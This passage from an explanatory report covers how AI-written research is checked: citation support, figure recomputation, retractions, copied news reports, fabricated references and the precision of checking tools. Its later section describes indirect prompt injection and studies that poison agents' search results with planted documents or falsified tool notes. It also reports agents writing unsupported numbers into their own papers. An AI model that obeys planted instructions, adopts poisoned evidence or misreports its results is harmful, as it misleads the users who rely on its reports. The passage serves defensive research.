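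The 84.7% figure probably overstates the share of AI-Q's errors that began with the orchestrator. The method works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. AI-Q's researchers made mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences that Hirsch and colleagues sampled, yet the method attributed only 14.8% of the final errors to them and none to the planner. In a test on 50 sentences, the method chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time.

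The findings suggested two simple fixes for AI-Q: instructing the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and giving it extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. On a larger set of 50 questions, each fix raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

### What only a truth check can settle

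A support check can usually settle a disagreement about what a source contains. UBS's complaint about KPMG's description of its AI was partly such a disagreement. Checking legal citations also requires distinguishing whether a report describes a law or case faithfully from whether that law or case supports the point at issue. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of legal research reports, scores these separately. A report could quote a real judgment accurately and still apply it to a situation the judgment doesn't cover.

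Checking whether a claim is true can't replace checking whether its source supports it. Seo and colleagues asked ten models the same question about vitamin A in fish oil, and all ten reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations did not support the text. A checker that tested only the conclusion would have given all ten answers the same verdict, even though some cited pages that don't support them.

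But the same study shows why support isn't enough. Across 761,495 citations, 30.6% misrepresented their source and 27.1% led to a type of source the study classed as unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented 42.3% of its sources. Claude Haiku misrepresented only 12.3% but chose unsuitable ones 30.1% of the time. A support check alone would rank Haiku far ahead of GPT-5 and miss how often Haiku chose unsuitable sources.

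A source's type is easy to check but is only a rough guide to whether a claim is true, since a blog can be right and an official page can be years out of date. Only a truth check can show whether later studies have overturned a result, whether the author picked the one trial that agreed, or whether a claim with no citation is right.

The support check is still the sensible place to start, because it needs one document per citation and often shows the author what to fix. A claim that fails may be true, as the vaccine example shows, so the author should look for the right source before removing the sentence. A pass is enough when the text only reports what a study found. When the text presents the finding as fact and bases its argument on it, the checker should also search for evidence against the finding.

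## How figures are checked, and when two correct figures disagree

Before an agent compares a figure in a claim with one in a source, it has to make sure that both describe the same thing. The table lists what the agent must check for the claim that a daily walk lowers systolic blood pressure by 6 points.

| Detail | Question for the agent |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Is 6 the average fall, or the largest fall anyone had? |
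| Unit | Is it 6 millimetres of mercury or 6%? |
| Date | Did the researchers measure it after twelve weeks or after a year? |
| Population | Were the subjects all adults, or adults with high blood pressure? |
| Denominator | If the source gives a percentage, is it of everyone who enrolled or everyone who finished? |
| Rounding | Does 6 stand for 5.6? |
| Method of measurement | Did a nurse take one reading, or did people wear a monitor all day? |

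An agent that gets one of these wrong can raise a false alarm as easily as it can miss an error.

### From the page to a verdict

The check itself has five steps:

1. The agent locates the figure in the source's text or tables, along with the row label, column heading and notes that show what it measures.
2. It converts both numbers to the same unit and scale.
3. If the source doesn't print the figure, the agent runs code to calculate it from figures that the source does print.
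4. It sets a tolerance, which is how far apart the two numbers may be.
5. It decides whether the numbers agree, conflict or can't be compared.

A prompt in *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) shows how the third step can work. The model writes a short piece of Python or SQL (a language for querying databases), a program runs it on the table, and the model gets the result before it writes more code or gives a verdict. The model still chooses which rows and columns the program uses in the arithmetic.

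Simple reading errors can ruin the first two steps. When Polat and colleagues first tested models on physical constants, about 23 of the roughly 29 apparent errors were correct values. The models had written them in scientific notation, and the program had dropped the exponents. Accuracy seemed to rise from 84% to 99% after the check, mostly because the models had restated the same values in a form the program could read. With the program fixed, accuracy was about 95% both before and after the check.

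If the draft should reproduce a value exactly, the tolerance only has to cover rounding. For a printed number with d decimals, the rule is

|recomputed value − printed value| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ.

A printed 81.8 can stand for anything from 81.75 to 81.85, so a recomputed 81.8421 passes.

The tolerance has to be wider when the inputs are rounded. Suppose a source prints 12.4 and 9.3, and the draft gives the difference as 3.2. Subtraction gives 3.1, but the original values might have been 12.449 and 9.251, which would make 3.2 correct. The two inputs and the printed difference can each be off by 0.05, so the checker should allow a discrepancy of 0.15. Some measured quantities need an even wider tolerance. For formation energies, Polat and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.15 electronvolts per atom or 25%.

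### A percentage with the wrong denominator

Suppose Okafor and Lind enrolled 240 people in their walking trial and 200 finished it. The paper reports that blood pressure fell in 75% of those who finished, but the draft reports this as 75% of those who enrolled.

A checker that searches the paper for "75%" will find it and pass the sentence. An agent that asks what the percentage is a percentage of will look for the counts. It finds that blood pressure fell in 150 people and runs two divisions:

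150 ÷ 200 = 75%, and 150 ÷ 240 = 62.5%.

The agent should flag the sentence because the draft's 75% is a share of the people who finished the trial, not of everyone who enrolled. The author can keep 75% and change "enrolled" to "finished", or write that the trial recorded a fall in 62.5% of those who enrolled. The second version needs "recorded" because nobody measured the 40 people who left.

### A total that its table contradicts

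Suppose the draft says that 254 people took part at four clinics, but its own table lists 84, 67, 52 and 41, which add up to 244. Counts of people involve no rounding, so the tolerance is zero and the two figures conflict.

The sum doesn't show which figure is wrong. If the original paper lists 51 people at the fourth clinic, the total is right and the table has a wrong digit. An agent that automatically changed the total to 244 would have added a second error. (With rounded percentages, a small discrepancy may not be an error at all. Four shares rounded to one decimal can add up to anything from 99.8% to 100.2%.)

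A long financial document can contain many figures that should agree. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) presents AutoCheck, a system that looks for the same quantity in different tables and compares the values. It cut auditors' working hours by 52% to 68% in real use.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI reviewers notice errors like these. They planted errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers. The numerical errors ranged from a figure in the abstract that differed from the body in the second decimal place to percentages that added up to more than 100%. The table shows the share of numerical errors that Claude Opus 4.7 caught on its own and in Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs.

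| Reviewer | Instructions | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | One sentence | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| Claude Code | One sentence | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Plain model | Detailed | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| Claude Code | Detailed | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The ability to run code raised detection by 12 points in astrophysics when the agent had detailed instructions. The gain in machine learning was small and could be chance, and the researchers note that those papers had fewer numerical statements to check. When given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, the agent wrote no scripts for the astrophysics papers and did worse than the plain model. Fewer than 10% of Claude Code's flags on unaltered papers were clearly false when it had detailed instructions, though that figure covers all kinds of errors.

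### Why a matching number proves little

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. They traced 211 reported results from 18 papers back to the agents' files and found no proper support for 53 of them. Only 6 of the 53 did not appear anywhere in the files as an experimental result, and the other 47 were real values of something else. In one paper, a reported error of 0.045 was a standard deviation from a different run. In another, a multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

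A program that accepts any number it finds in the files therefore passed 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers built a stricter checker that also compares the words around the number with the label on the stored value. It then repeats the comparison for up to ten slightly different numbers and certifies the original only if it scores higher than all of them.

The strict checker certified 85 results, and 78 of these were properly supported. It left about half of the properly supported results uncertified, so an uncertified result needs another look and shouldn't count as an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the labels and values that the checker had retrieved, recognised 95% of the supported results but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the strict checker. On results that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted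 were properly supported.

### Recomputing from the raw data

Lookup can also miss a correct figure because it is new, such as an average that an agent calculates for its paper and that may not appear anywhere else. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) therefore requires the writing agent to supply a few lines of Python with each number. The code must calculate the number from data files that existed before the writing session, and it may not contain the printed value. A separate program reruns the code and applies the rounding rule above.

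Two models checked 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers. The models did not see the agents' code, and they agreed that 13 numbers were wrong and 193 were right.

| Method | Wrong numbers caught (of 13) | Right numbers flagged (of 193) |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of stored values | 1 | 22 |
| Recomputation | 12 | 24 |

Recomputation was far better at finding errors, but two-thirds of its flags on these numbers were false alarms, partly because errors were rare. People then recalculated 122 of the numbers by hand and found 16 errors, 14 of which recomputation had caught. In one error, an agent had written "48 points" for 48 episodes out of 200, which is 24 percentage points.

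In both misses, the code did the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong inputs. One agent counted 14 data series where the sentence referred to 12, because two of the 14 were variants of others. Another used the wrong denominator and printed 19.6% instead of 19.7%. Someone still has to check the denominator when code does the division.

Nguyen and Bagci also planted up to six errors in each of 24 drafts and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise the drafts. It left an average of 3.08 errors per draft with no check and 2.96 when it could choose to run the check. When the check ran automatically after every edit, no errors remained. Other models did better with the optional check, but a user can't rely on that. The method needs the raw data, so it suits an author checking a generated paper better than a reader who has only the PDF.

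### How well models read figures they are given

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which sets shared tasks for fact-checking researchers, describes numerical claims as harder for language models than other claims. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) tested whether models could check such claims when given the correct evidence, without having to search for it. They took true claims from fact-checking websites and made them false by changing the numbers. In one claim, an unemployment rate of 3.5% became "six percent", while the evidence still gave 3.5%.

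GPT-5.4 Pro caught 74.0% of the altered claims and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 73.9%. These averages understate how well the models compared numbers. GPT-5.4 Pro caught about 90% of the claims in which a random number replaced the right one, but only 17% of those in which "#" symbols hid the number. The researchers counted claims with hidden numbers as false, although such claims don't give a wrong figure. Without those claims, GPT-5.4 Pro would have scored about 87%. More worrying, it also rejected 22% of the unaltered, true claims.

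Small Qwen3 models trained on altered claims scored up to 98.7%. Some of that came from learning the rules of the test, since a model trained without hidden numbers caught only 13% of them. But models trained without random replacements or ranges still caught more than 90% of those.

*DataSTORM* (2026) examines a system that writes reports from large databases and cites the query behind each figure. One of the researchers checked 50 figures by hand and found that 43 matched the cited result, 5 did not and 2 were unclear. None of the queries was clearly wrong. In the 5 mismatches, the system had found the right data but misreported it. A program could catch this kind of error by comparing each figure with the query result.

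### 107 correct values that looked like errors

All these tests rested on the assumption that the reference was right for the claim. Polat and colleagues found a case where that assumption failed. They asked models for band gaps, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a material, and compared the answers with the Materials Project database. The comparison flagged 116 band gaps as errors, but 107 of them were correct.

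The models had given experimental band gaps, while the database listed band gaps calculated by a method that typically gives values 1 to 2 electronvolts too low. When the researchers accepted a value that was right by either standard, the band-gap error rate fell from 34.6% to zero. If they had not noticed the difference, their system would have prompted the models to replace good experimental values with less accurate calculated ones.

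Calculated and experimental formation energies differ by only 0.11 electronvolts per atom on average, and accepting either one lowered the error rate only from 33.7% to 31.3%. Correct values also disagreed outside materials science. The Sackur–Tetrode constant, used to calculate the entropy of a gas, has different official values for two reference pressures. The answer key had the older value, so models that gave the modern one were marked wrong.

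Polat and colleagues conclude from this that the checker should establish which standard its reference uses before it grades anything. Where documented standards give different values, it should accept either, and it should never "correct" an experimental value to a calculated one.

The rule works well for an answer that doesn't name a standard, but it is too lenient for one that does. If a draft says that a band gap was measured but gives the calculated value, the sentence is wrong even though the number appears in a respected database. If a walking trial found a fall of 6 points in clinic readings and 4 on all-day monitors, a draft that gives either figure alone isn't wrong, but the agent should suggest naming the method. Likewise, if the draft attributes the 6 points to the monitors, the agent should flag the error.

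### CompareDR's instructions to its checker

*CompareDR*, published in November 2026, is a benchmark that compares deep research reports on the same question, using 360 reports from nine systems. Its checker's prompt includes some of these precautions. The checker must preserve a claim's scale, dates, denominator and conditions, and must not rely on unverified PDF tables alone for exact arithmetic.

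The warning about tables is sensible because extracting text from a PDF can move a number into the wrong row or column, and code will then do correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. An agent can guard against this by looking at an image of the page or finding the same data in a spreadsheet.

Dates can require a separate lookup. One task allowed only research from before May 2024, and a report cited a study dated only "2024". The checker found that the journal had published it on 27 September, and the judge lowered the report's score.

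The benchmark doesn't measure whether the instructions make checks of figures more accurate. Its judgments matched human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, with or without the checker's findings. But people can prefer a report for its analysis or clarity even if a figure in it is wrong, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence against the instructions.

### Which errors need calculation or knowledge of the field

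| Error | What it takes to catch it |
|---|---|
| A miscopied digit or year | Lookup in the right source |
| A real value attached to the wrong quantity | Lookup that also compares labels |
| A wrong total, difference or conversion | Recomputation |
| A percentage with the wrong denominator | Recomputation, once the agent knows which group the sentence means |
| Two values from different methods of measurement | Knowledge of the field |
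| A correct figure that gives a misleading impression | Knowledge of the field |

Huang and colleagues include the last kind in their list of errors in deep research reports. Their example is a "50% gain in recall", from 0.2% to 0.3%. The percentage is correct, so it will pass both lookup and recomputation, but someone who knows the subject will see that a system that finds 0.3% of what it should is still useless.

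*ScientistCrew* (2026) checked five generated papers by hand and found that the numbers were almost always right. Most of the remaining errors were claims about a wider class of methods or settings than the generated paper had tested. An agent can confirm every figure in such a paper without noticing that the conclusion is too broad.

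## What happens when the evidence found is false or planted

A checker that relies on outside evidence inherits the errors in that evidence. A search may return a paper with an honest mistake in it, or ten pages that copy one report and look like ten separate confirmations. It may return an entry for a work that never existed, because fabricated references have begun to enter the indexes. It may also return something that someone wrote to mislead. A defence that works against one of these problems can be useless against another.

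### Papers that journals have retracted

A journal can retract a paper that turns out to be seriously wrong, whether through fraud or an honest mistake, but other authors often keep citing it. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined a random sample of 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex had records for 397 of them, and 53% of the 400 had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction.

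If a journal had retracted Okafor and Lind's walking paper, the reference would still pass an existence check because its details would be correct. It would also pass a support check because the paper would still report the 6 points. But a program could catch the retraction with one more lookup, such as in OpenAlex, which flagged 392 of the 397 papers as retracted.

A model working from memory does much worse. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Each model wrongly described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. The models made only 28 false claims of retraction among 34,070 sound articles.

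Models also use retracted work without warning the reader. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. It proposes a score for generated research:

score = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support a claim)

A report with 40 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers, would score 0.95. Because retractions are rare, most reports will score close to 1, so the score is more useful on disputed subjects. The score also doesn't reflect the many mistaken papers that no journal has retracted, which the checker has to compare with other studies.

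### One report in many places

Comparing sources helps only if they are independent. Suppose a press release announces the walking trial and twelve news sites reprint it. An agent that counts sites would count twelve confirmations of the 6 points, though all of them come from one press release.

Such copying is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles for near-identical text and linked 18.9% of them to a copy at another outlet. They then tested whether models mistake copies for confirmation. They made up false claims about invented people, whom the models could know nothing about, and presented the claims as news reports. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted.

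| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The copies strongly swayed the two smaller models, and the note made no significant difference. For the Gemini models, the rise from one report to three could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every true claim that came with the note, though it otherwise seems to have handled the note perfectly. It apparently treated the note as a warning instead of correctly counting the three reports as one.

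A safer method is to remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues grouped reports with similar text and showed the model only the earliest one in each group. In simulations with four models, this lowered the share of copied lies the models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

Requiring two separate groups, without having a model judge the claim, worked badly. The program recognised a lightly edited copy 92% of the time. If a false story has ten copies, the chance that the program misses at least one is

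1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%,

and a single missed copy looks like a second source.

Text matching fails on reworded articles. The program linked none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore also measured how many of the names, dates and figures in a later report were missing from the earlier one, since independent reporting usually adds some. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of cases where journalists had reworked the same agency story or press release, because journalists tend to add their own details. It also can't detect separate sources that have agreed to tell the same lie.

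According to *LaunderBench* (2026), professional fact-checkers trace a repeated claim back to its origin rather than count how often it appears. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) similarly instructs a model to group the cited sources by "evidence root" and pass the claim only if there are at least two roots. Two reporters who each gathered their own facts about an event count as independent, while two queries to the same dataset don't.

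*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) turns this into a formal rule for agents that record where each piece of information came from. If R(u) and R(v) are the sets of original sources behind records u and v, the records are independent only if

R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅.

Two records are independent only if each has a known original source and they have none in common. All twelve news sites in the walking example drew on the same press release, so no two of them are independent. The rule is strict, but it depends on knowing the origins, and a news site may not mention that it worked from a press release.

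### Fabricated references that indexes list

The best-known reference to a nonexistent paper predates today's language models. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) describes how Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired statistics professor, tried to find the article "The art of writing a scientific article". Neither the article nor its journal existed, but the database Web of Science showed almost 400 citations to it. *The phantom reference strikes again* (Harzing, 2019) explains that the publisher Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format theirs. Tay discusses a more recent case, a nonexistent education paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar.

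Generated references can also end up in the indexes used to check citations. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Google Scholar alerted the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac to a citation of his work in a dental journal, but he didn't recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Zhao and colleagues found a steep rise since 2024 in titles that they could not link to any real publication but that Google Scholar already listed as cited by other papers. They warn that such entries may weaken the tools people use to detect fabrications.

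*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew an earlier projection that errors would accumulate from one generation of survey papers to the next, after a recheck found that about 0.1% of references were fabricated. It calls the copying of such references into later papers an open question.

A checker can fairly easily avoid accepting a fabricated reference just because other papers repeat it. An entry that Google Scholar built from other papers' reference lists shows only that someone cited the work, so the checker should look for the work itself or a record that its publisher supplied. If it finds neither, it should pass the case to a person, although this will delay the approval of some real works that exist only in print.

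### A disease that doesn't exist

Planted material can pass all these tests. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition, "bixonimania", and blamed it on screens and eye-rubbing. They posted two fake studies on a preprint server to see whether language models would accept them as real, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. The studies listed invented authors and named the "University of Fellowship of the Ring" among their funders. ChatGPT and Gemini still treated the disease as real, according to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*.

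*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints in a paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. Until the retraction, an existence check would have passed a reference to the preprints, and a support check would have found the disease described in them. An agent searching the wider literature for the claim would have found a peer-reviewed paper that seemed to confirm it. To notice the problem, the agent would have had to trace that paper's evidence back to the preprints and check who wrote them.

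### Hidden instructions and false content

Security researchers have mostly studied indirect prompt injection, in which a web page contains a command meant for any agent that reads it, and the agent carries out the command as if its user had given it. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that an attacker can achieve the same effect with false information instead of a command.

He compares two pages that sell airline tickets for £100. One contains an instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. A filter could detect that instruction, or an agent could refuse to follow it. The other page contains only a statement that 90% of the price will be refunded after three days. The agent should take this offer into account if it is genuine, but nothing in the wording shows whether it is.

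Many defences keep a page's text separate from the user's instructions, so that the agent treats the page as data and never as a command. A citation checker needs this protection because a page could contain an instruction to pass a reference. The separation does not protect against false claims, because they are already data, and an agent that correctly ignores every command on a page can still accept them as evidence.

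As a defence, Schlichtkrull proposes that the agent check facts before relying on them. An agent checking the 6-point claim might, for example, find a shoe company's page reporting a trial in which walking lowered blood pressure by 12 points.

1. The agent decides whether the claim is worth checking. It can let minor details pass, but the 12 points could change its verdict.
2. It searches for other evidence about the claim, including fact-checks that people have already published.
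3. It investigates the source. Here it would find that the company sells walking shoes, and might find that nobody registered the trial.
4. It weighs the evidence and decides whether to believe the claim. It needs rules for cases where it finds nothing or the evidence conflicts.
5. It tells the user which sources it accepted or rejected, and why.

To test the idea, he wrote 60 scenarios with help from Claude Opus 4, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each, a search had returned a misleading document and the agent had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. He tested 19 models with no help, with a sentence refuting the document, with a critical description of its source, and with both. The table shows the share of misleading documents that the models included in their summaries.

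| Model | No help | Refutation | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 43% | 12% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Command R+ | 98% | 77% | 38% | 32% |
| Average of all 19 | 88% | 39% | 15% | 5% |

Charity scams were the hardest to resist, and only one model rejected any of the ten. A fake appeal after a disaster may also be hard to check, because the user wants to donate quickly and reliable evidence takes time to appear.

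The results show that models can use good evidence about a claim or its source, but not that they can find it. Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations and warnings, which were always right, but he notes that the best automatic fact-checkers judge only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly. Every document in the test was misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. *Fact2Fiction* (2025) shows that attackers can lead fact-checking agents to the wrong verdict by poisoning the evidence.

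### When one misleading document is enough

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open-source agents that did their own searching, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. For each of 100 research questions, they chose a false conclusion, confirmed by hand that it was false, and generated documents that supported it. They added these documents to the agents' search results without posting anything on the public web. They counted a report as misled only if it adopted the false conclusion as its own.

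None of the reports did so without the documents, but 54.7% did with a single document. The rate rose only to 61.0% with three documents and was 58.3% with five, so repetition mattered much less than in the news experiment. A document's position in the search results made almost no difference.

Timing had the largest effect: 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion when the documents appeared in the first search, compared with 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that finds a false claim early may still find something that contradicts it. Presentation also mattered, with rates of 61.0% for documents that looked like academic papers and 37.5% for those that looked like social media posts. The 54.7% figure comes from documents that looked like papers from leading institutions, so it is close to a worst case.

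Zhu and colleagues separate finding a document from believing it:

share of reports misled = share that found a planted document × share of those that adopted its conclusion

With the model Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow found the documents 94% of the time and accepted their claims in 80.9% of those cases, or 76% overall. WebThinker found them 72% of the time and accepted their claims in 76.4% of those cases, or 55% overall. The acceptance rates were close, so WebThinker did better with this model mainly because it found the documents less often.

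Five models with web search each examined every document, and the researchers revised or dropped any document that even one of them accepted. All five therefore classified all 5,933 documents in the final set as misleading, so the result doesn't measure their accuracy. It also doesn't show how well a checker without search would have done. The three models that ran the open-source agents were among the five. They classified every document as misleading when that was their only task, but still often adopted a document's conclusion during a long research job.

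The researchers also tried two defences on DeerFlow, which adopted 60–76% of the false conclusions without them, depending on the model. An instruction to verify important claims during the research lowered the range to 37–57%. A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58%. Using both gave 15–62%, and with Intern-S1-Pro the combination did worse than either defence alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated results as the first, so it could find the planted document again and take it as support, as could any checker that uses the writer's search engine.

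Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lazy Grounding* that even true evidence can mislead search agents when it answers a slightly different question.

### Trusting a tool that reports no problem

Evidence can also come from a program, such as a reference checker that reports a match. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied how models respond when a tool is wrong, though they tested software audits rather than citation checks. Models looked for security flaws in C and C++ code using notes from an analysis program, and the researchers had falsified some of these notes. The falsified notes either described a safety check that the code didn't contain (a false assurance) or reported that an existing check was missing (a false alarm).

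False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked to check each note separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, which suggests that it could usually detect a false assurance but often didn't check.

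Telling a model to be careful did not work reliably. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 64% to 82% on one set of code, but the gain on another set was small and could have been chance. Checking the notes in a separate step and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better, raising accuracy with false assurances from 54% to 66% in a test planned in advance. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

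The asymmetry may not carry over to references. In the software audits, the model could check an alarm against the code it was given. A model told that a database has no record of a paper can't disprove this by rereading the reference, and GPT-5.1 tended to flag references after one failed lookup. False assurances are more alike in the two settings. If a tool labels a reference "verified" because the title matches, a model may never check the author list. The tool should therefore return the record it found along with its verdict, and a separate step should compare that record with the reference.

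### What each defence can and can't do

Treating page text as data is an essential defense against hidden instructions, but it does not protect against false content. Requiring independent sources guards against copies of the same source, but colluding sources can still get through, and so can a single false source if the agent finds no others. Requiring two sources also leads the agent to reject true claims about new results that only one team has had time to report.

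Ranking sources by reputation gives only limited protection against false or planted evidence. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) found that 13 models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating a claim from the less credible sources was enough to reverse the preference. Planted documents can also easily imitate reputable sources. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted false conclusions in 8% of reports when the planted documents seemed to come from obscure sources, and in 54% when they seemed to come from leading institutions.

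Investigating a source is more promising than judging it by its name. In Schlichtkrull's experiment, warnings about the source worked better than refutations of the claims. For a paper, the agent can check whether the authors and institution exist and whether the institution lists the work. These checks would have exposed the bixonimania preprints, though they won't catch a real scientist who invents data.

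The other defences are easier to apply if the agent records where each piece of evidence came from. A later step can then merge copies, remove everything that depends on a retracted paper, and show a person which conclusions rest on a single source. The record can't show whether that source is right. The experiments on timing suggest using the record throughout the research, especially just before the agent writes its verdict.

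One argument for self-checks is that a model that never searches can't retrieve a planted page, and Metales and colleagues' results give this argument some support. Without any reports, their models accepted at most 1% of the false claims about invented people. But three of the models also judged genuine updates to facts they knew, and without reports they accepted only 5% or 6% of these. They accepted false claims about known facts at nearly the same rate, so they avoided false claims by rejecting almost everything new, whether or not it was true.

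A model's memory can also be contaminated. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers often train models on the same archives that now contain fabricated references. A self-check therefore avoids material planted after training, but not what was already in the training text. When a search result contradicts the model's memory, neither is automatically right, and the conflict is a good reason to look for the original source.

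## Can a checker's verdict stand without a person?

If a conference acts on a checker's verdicts, an author can lose a publication because of a false alarm. Whether people can be left out therefore depends largely on how often the tools flag good references.

### Five tools on the same references

Badalova and Mayr checked the references in three documents by hand and then ran five tools on them. Of the 104 references, 71 were sound. The other 33 had problems such as a wrong title, mismatched authors or a DOI that didn't work.

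| Tool | Problems caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

Even Hallucinator, the most precise of the five, was right only about half the time when it flagged a reference. HalRef was no more precise than flagging all 104 references, which would have given a precision of 32%. HalRef is designed for papers in the format of the ACL conferences on language technology, which may partly explain its result.

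One document supplied 26 of the 33 problems, so a different set of documents could easily change the ranking. The main result looks safer, because even HalluCiteChecker, which raised the fewest false alarms, flagged 28% of the good references. Badalova and Mayr consider the tools useful for a first screening, but they want a person to check the DOI, title, authors and venue of each flagged reference before anyone treats the verdict as final.

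### Why "not found" doesn't mean "does not exist"

A search can miss even a work that the database lists. Suppose Okafor and Lind published their walking study in Norwegian, but the draft gives the title in English. If the database lists the study under its Norwegian title, a search for the English title will fail. The machine learning conference ICLR (2026) had false alarms of this kind when it screened its submissions.

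Naddaf and Quill describe a larger test by *Nature*'s news team. The company Grounded AI ran its checker on more than 4,000 publications from 2025 and ranked them by risk, and the reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a work that didn't seem to exist. Another 22 were false alarms, because the suspicious references led to genuine publications. The reporters couldn't settle the remaining 13, some of which cited articles in regional journals in languages other than English.

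The reporters first tried the link or DOI, then searched the web, and finally checked the cited journal's archives. Unlike a failed search, the archives can show that a reference is wrong, because the cited pages of the cited volume may contain a different article.

### Ten thousand references

A checker's precision can be far higher in a test than in use, because test sets contain a much larger share of false references than ordinary papers do. CiteAudit, for example, sends each reference through a series of search agents. With Gemini 3 Flash, one of two judges for which Shi and colleagues have reported results, it caught 444 of 467 false references from real papers and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 genuine ones. Its precision was 75%, but 14% of the references in that test were false.

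Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references on arXiv were to nonexistent works by August 2025. At that rate, 10,000 references would include 39 fabricated ones and 9,961 others. If CiteAudit made errors as often as it did in the test, it would flag

39 × 444/467 ≈ 37 fabricated references, and

9,961 × 149/2,889 ≈ 514 good ones.

Only 37 of the 551 flags, or about 7%, would be right. For half the flags to be right, the checker could wrongly flag at most about one good reference in 270, whereas CiteAudit wrongly flagged about one in 19.

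The result changes a good deal with the assumptions. The first three rows below keep the error rates from the calculation above and vary the estimate of how common fabricated references are. The last two keep arXiv's rate of fabricated references and change the error rates.

| Assumption | Fabricated references flagged | Good references flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv's rate (0.39%) | 37 | 514 | 7% |
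| bioRxiv's rate (0.21%) | 20 | 515 | 4% |
| SSRN's rate (1.91%) | 182 | 506 | 26% |
| CiteAudit with Qwen as the judge | 39 | 345 | 10% |
| CiteAudit's results on altered references | 38 | 378 | 9% |

The choice of test set matters much more for GPT-5.2. All of its flags would be right if it performed as it did on Shi and colleagues' generated test, but fewer than 1% would be if it performed as it did on the real-world test.

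The calculation also slightly understates the checker's accuracy because it treats all 9,961 other references as correct. Some would be real works cited with the wrong author or year. CiteAudit would be right to flag those, but nobody should accuse the people who cited them of inventing a source.

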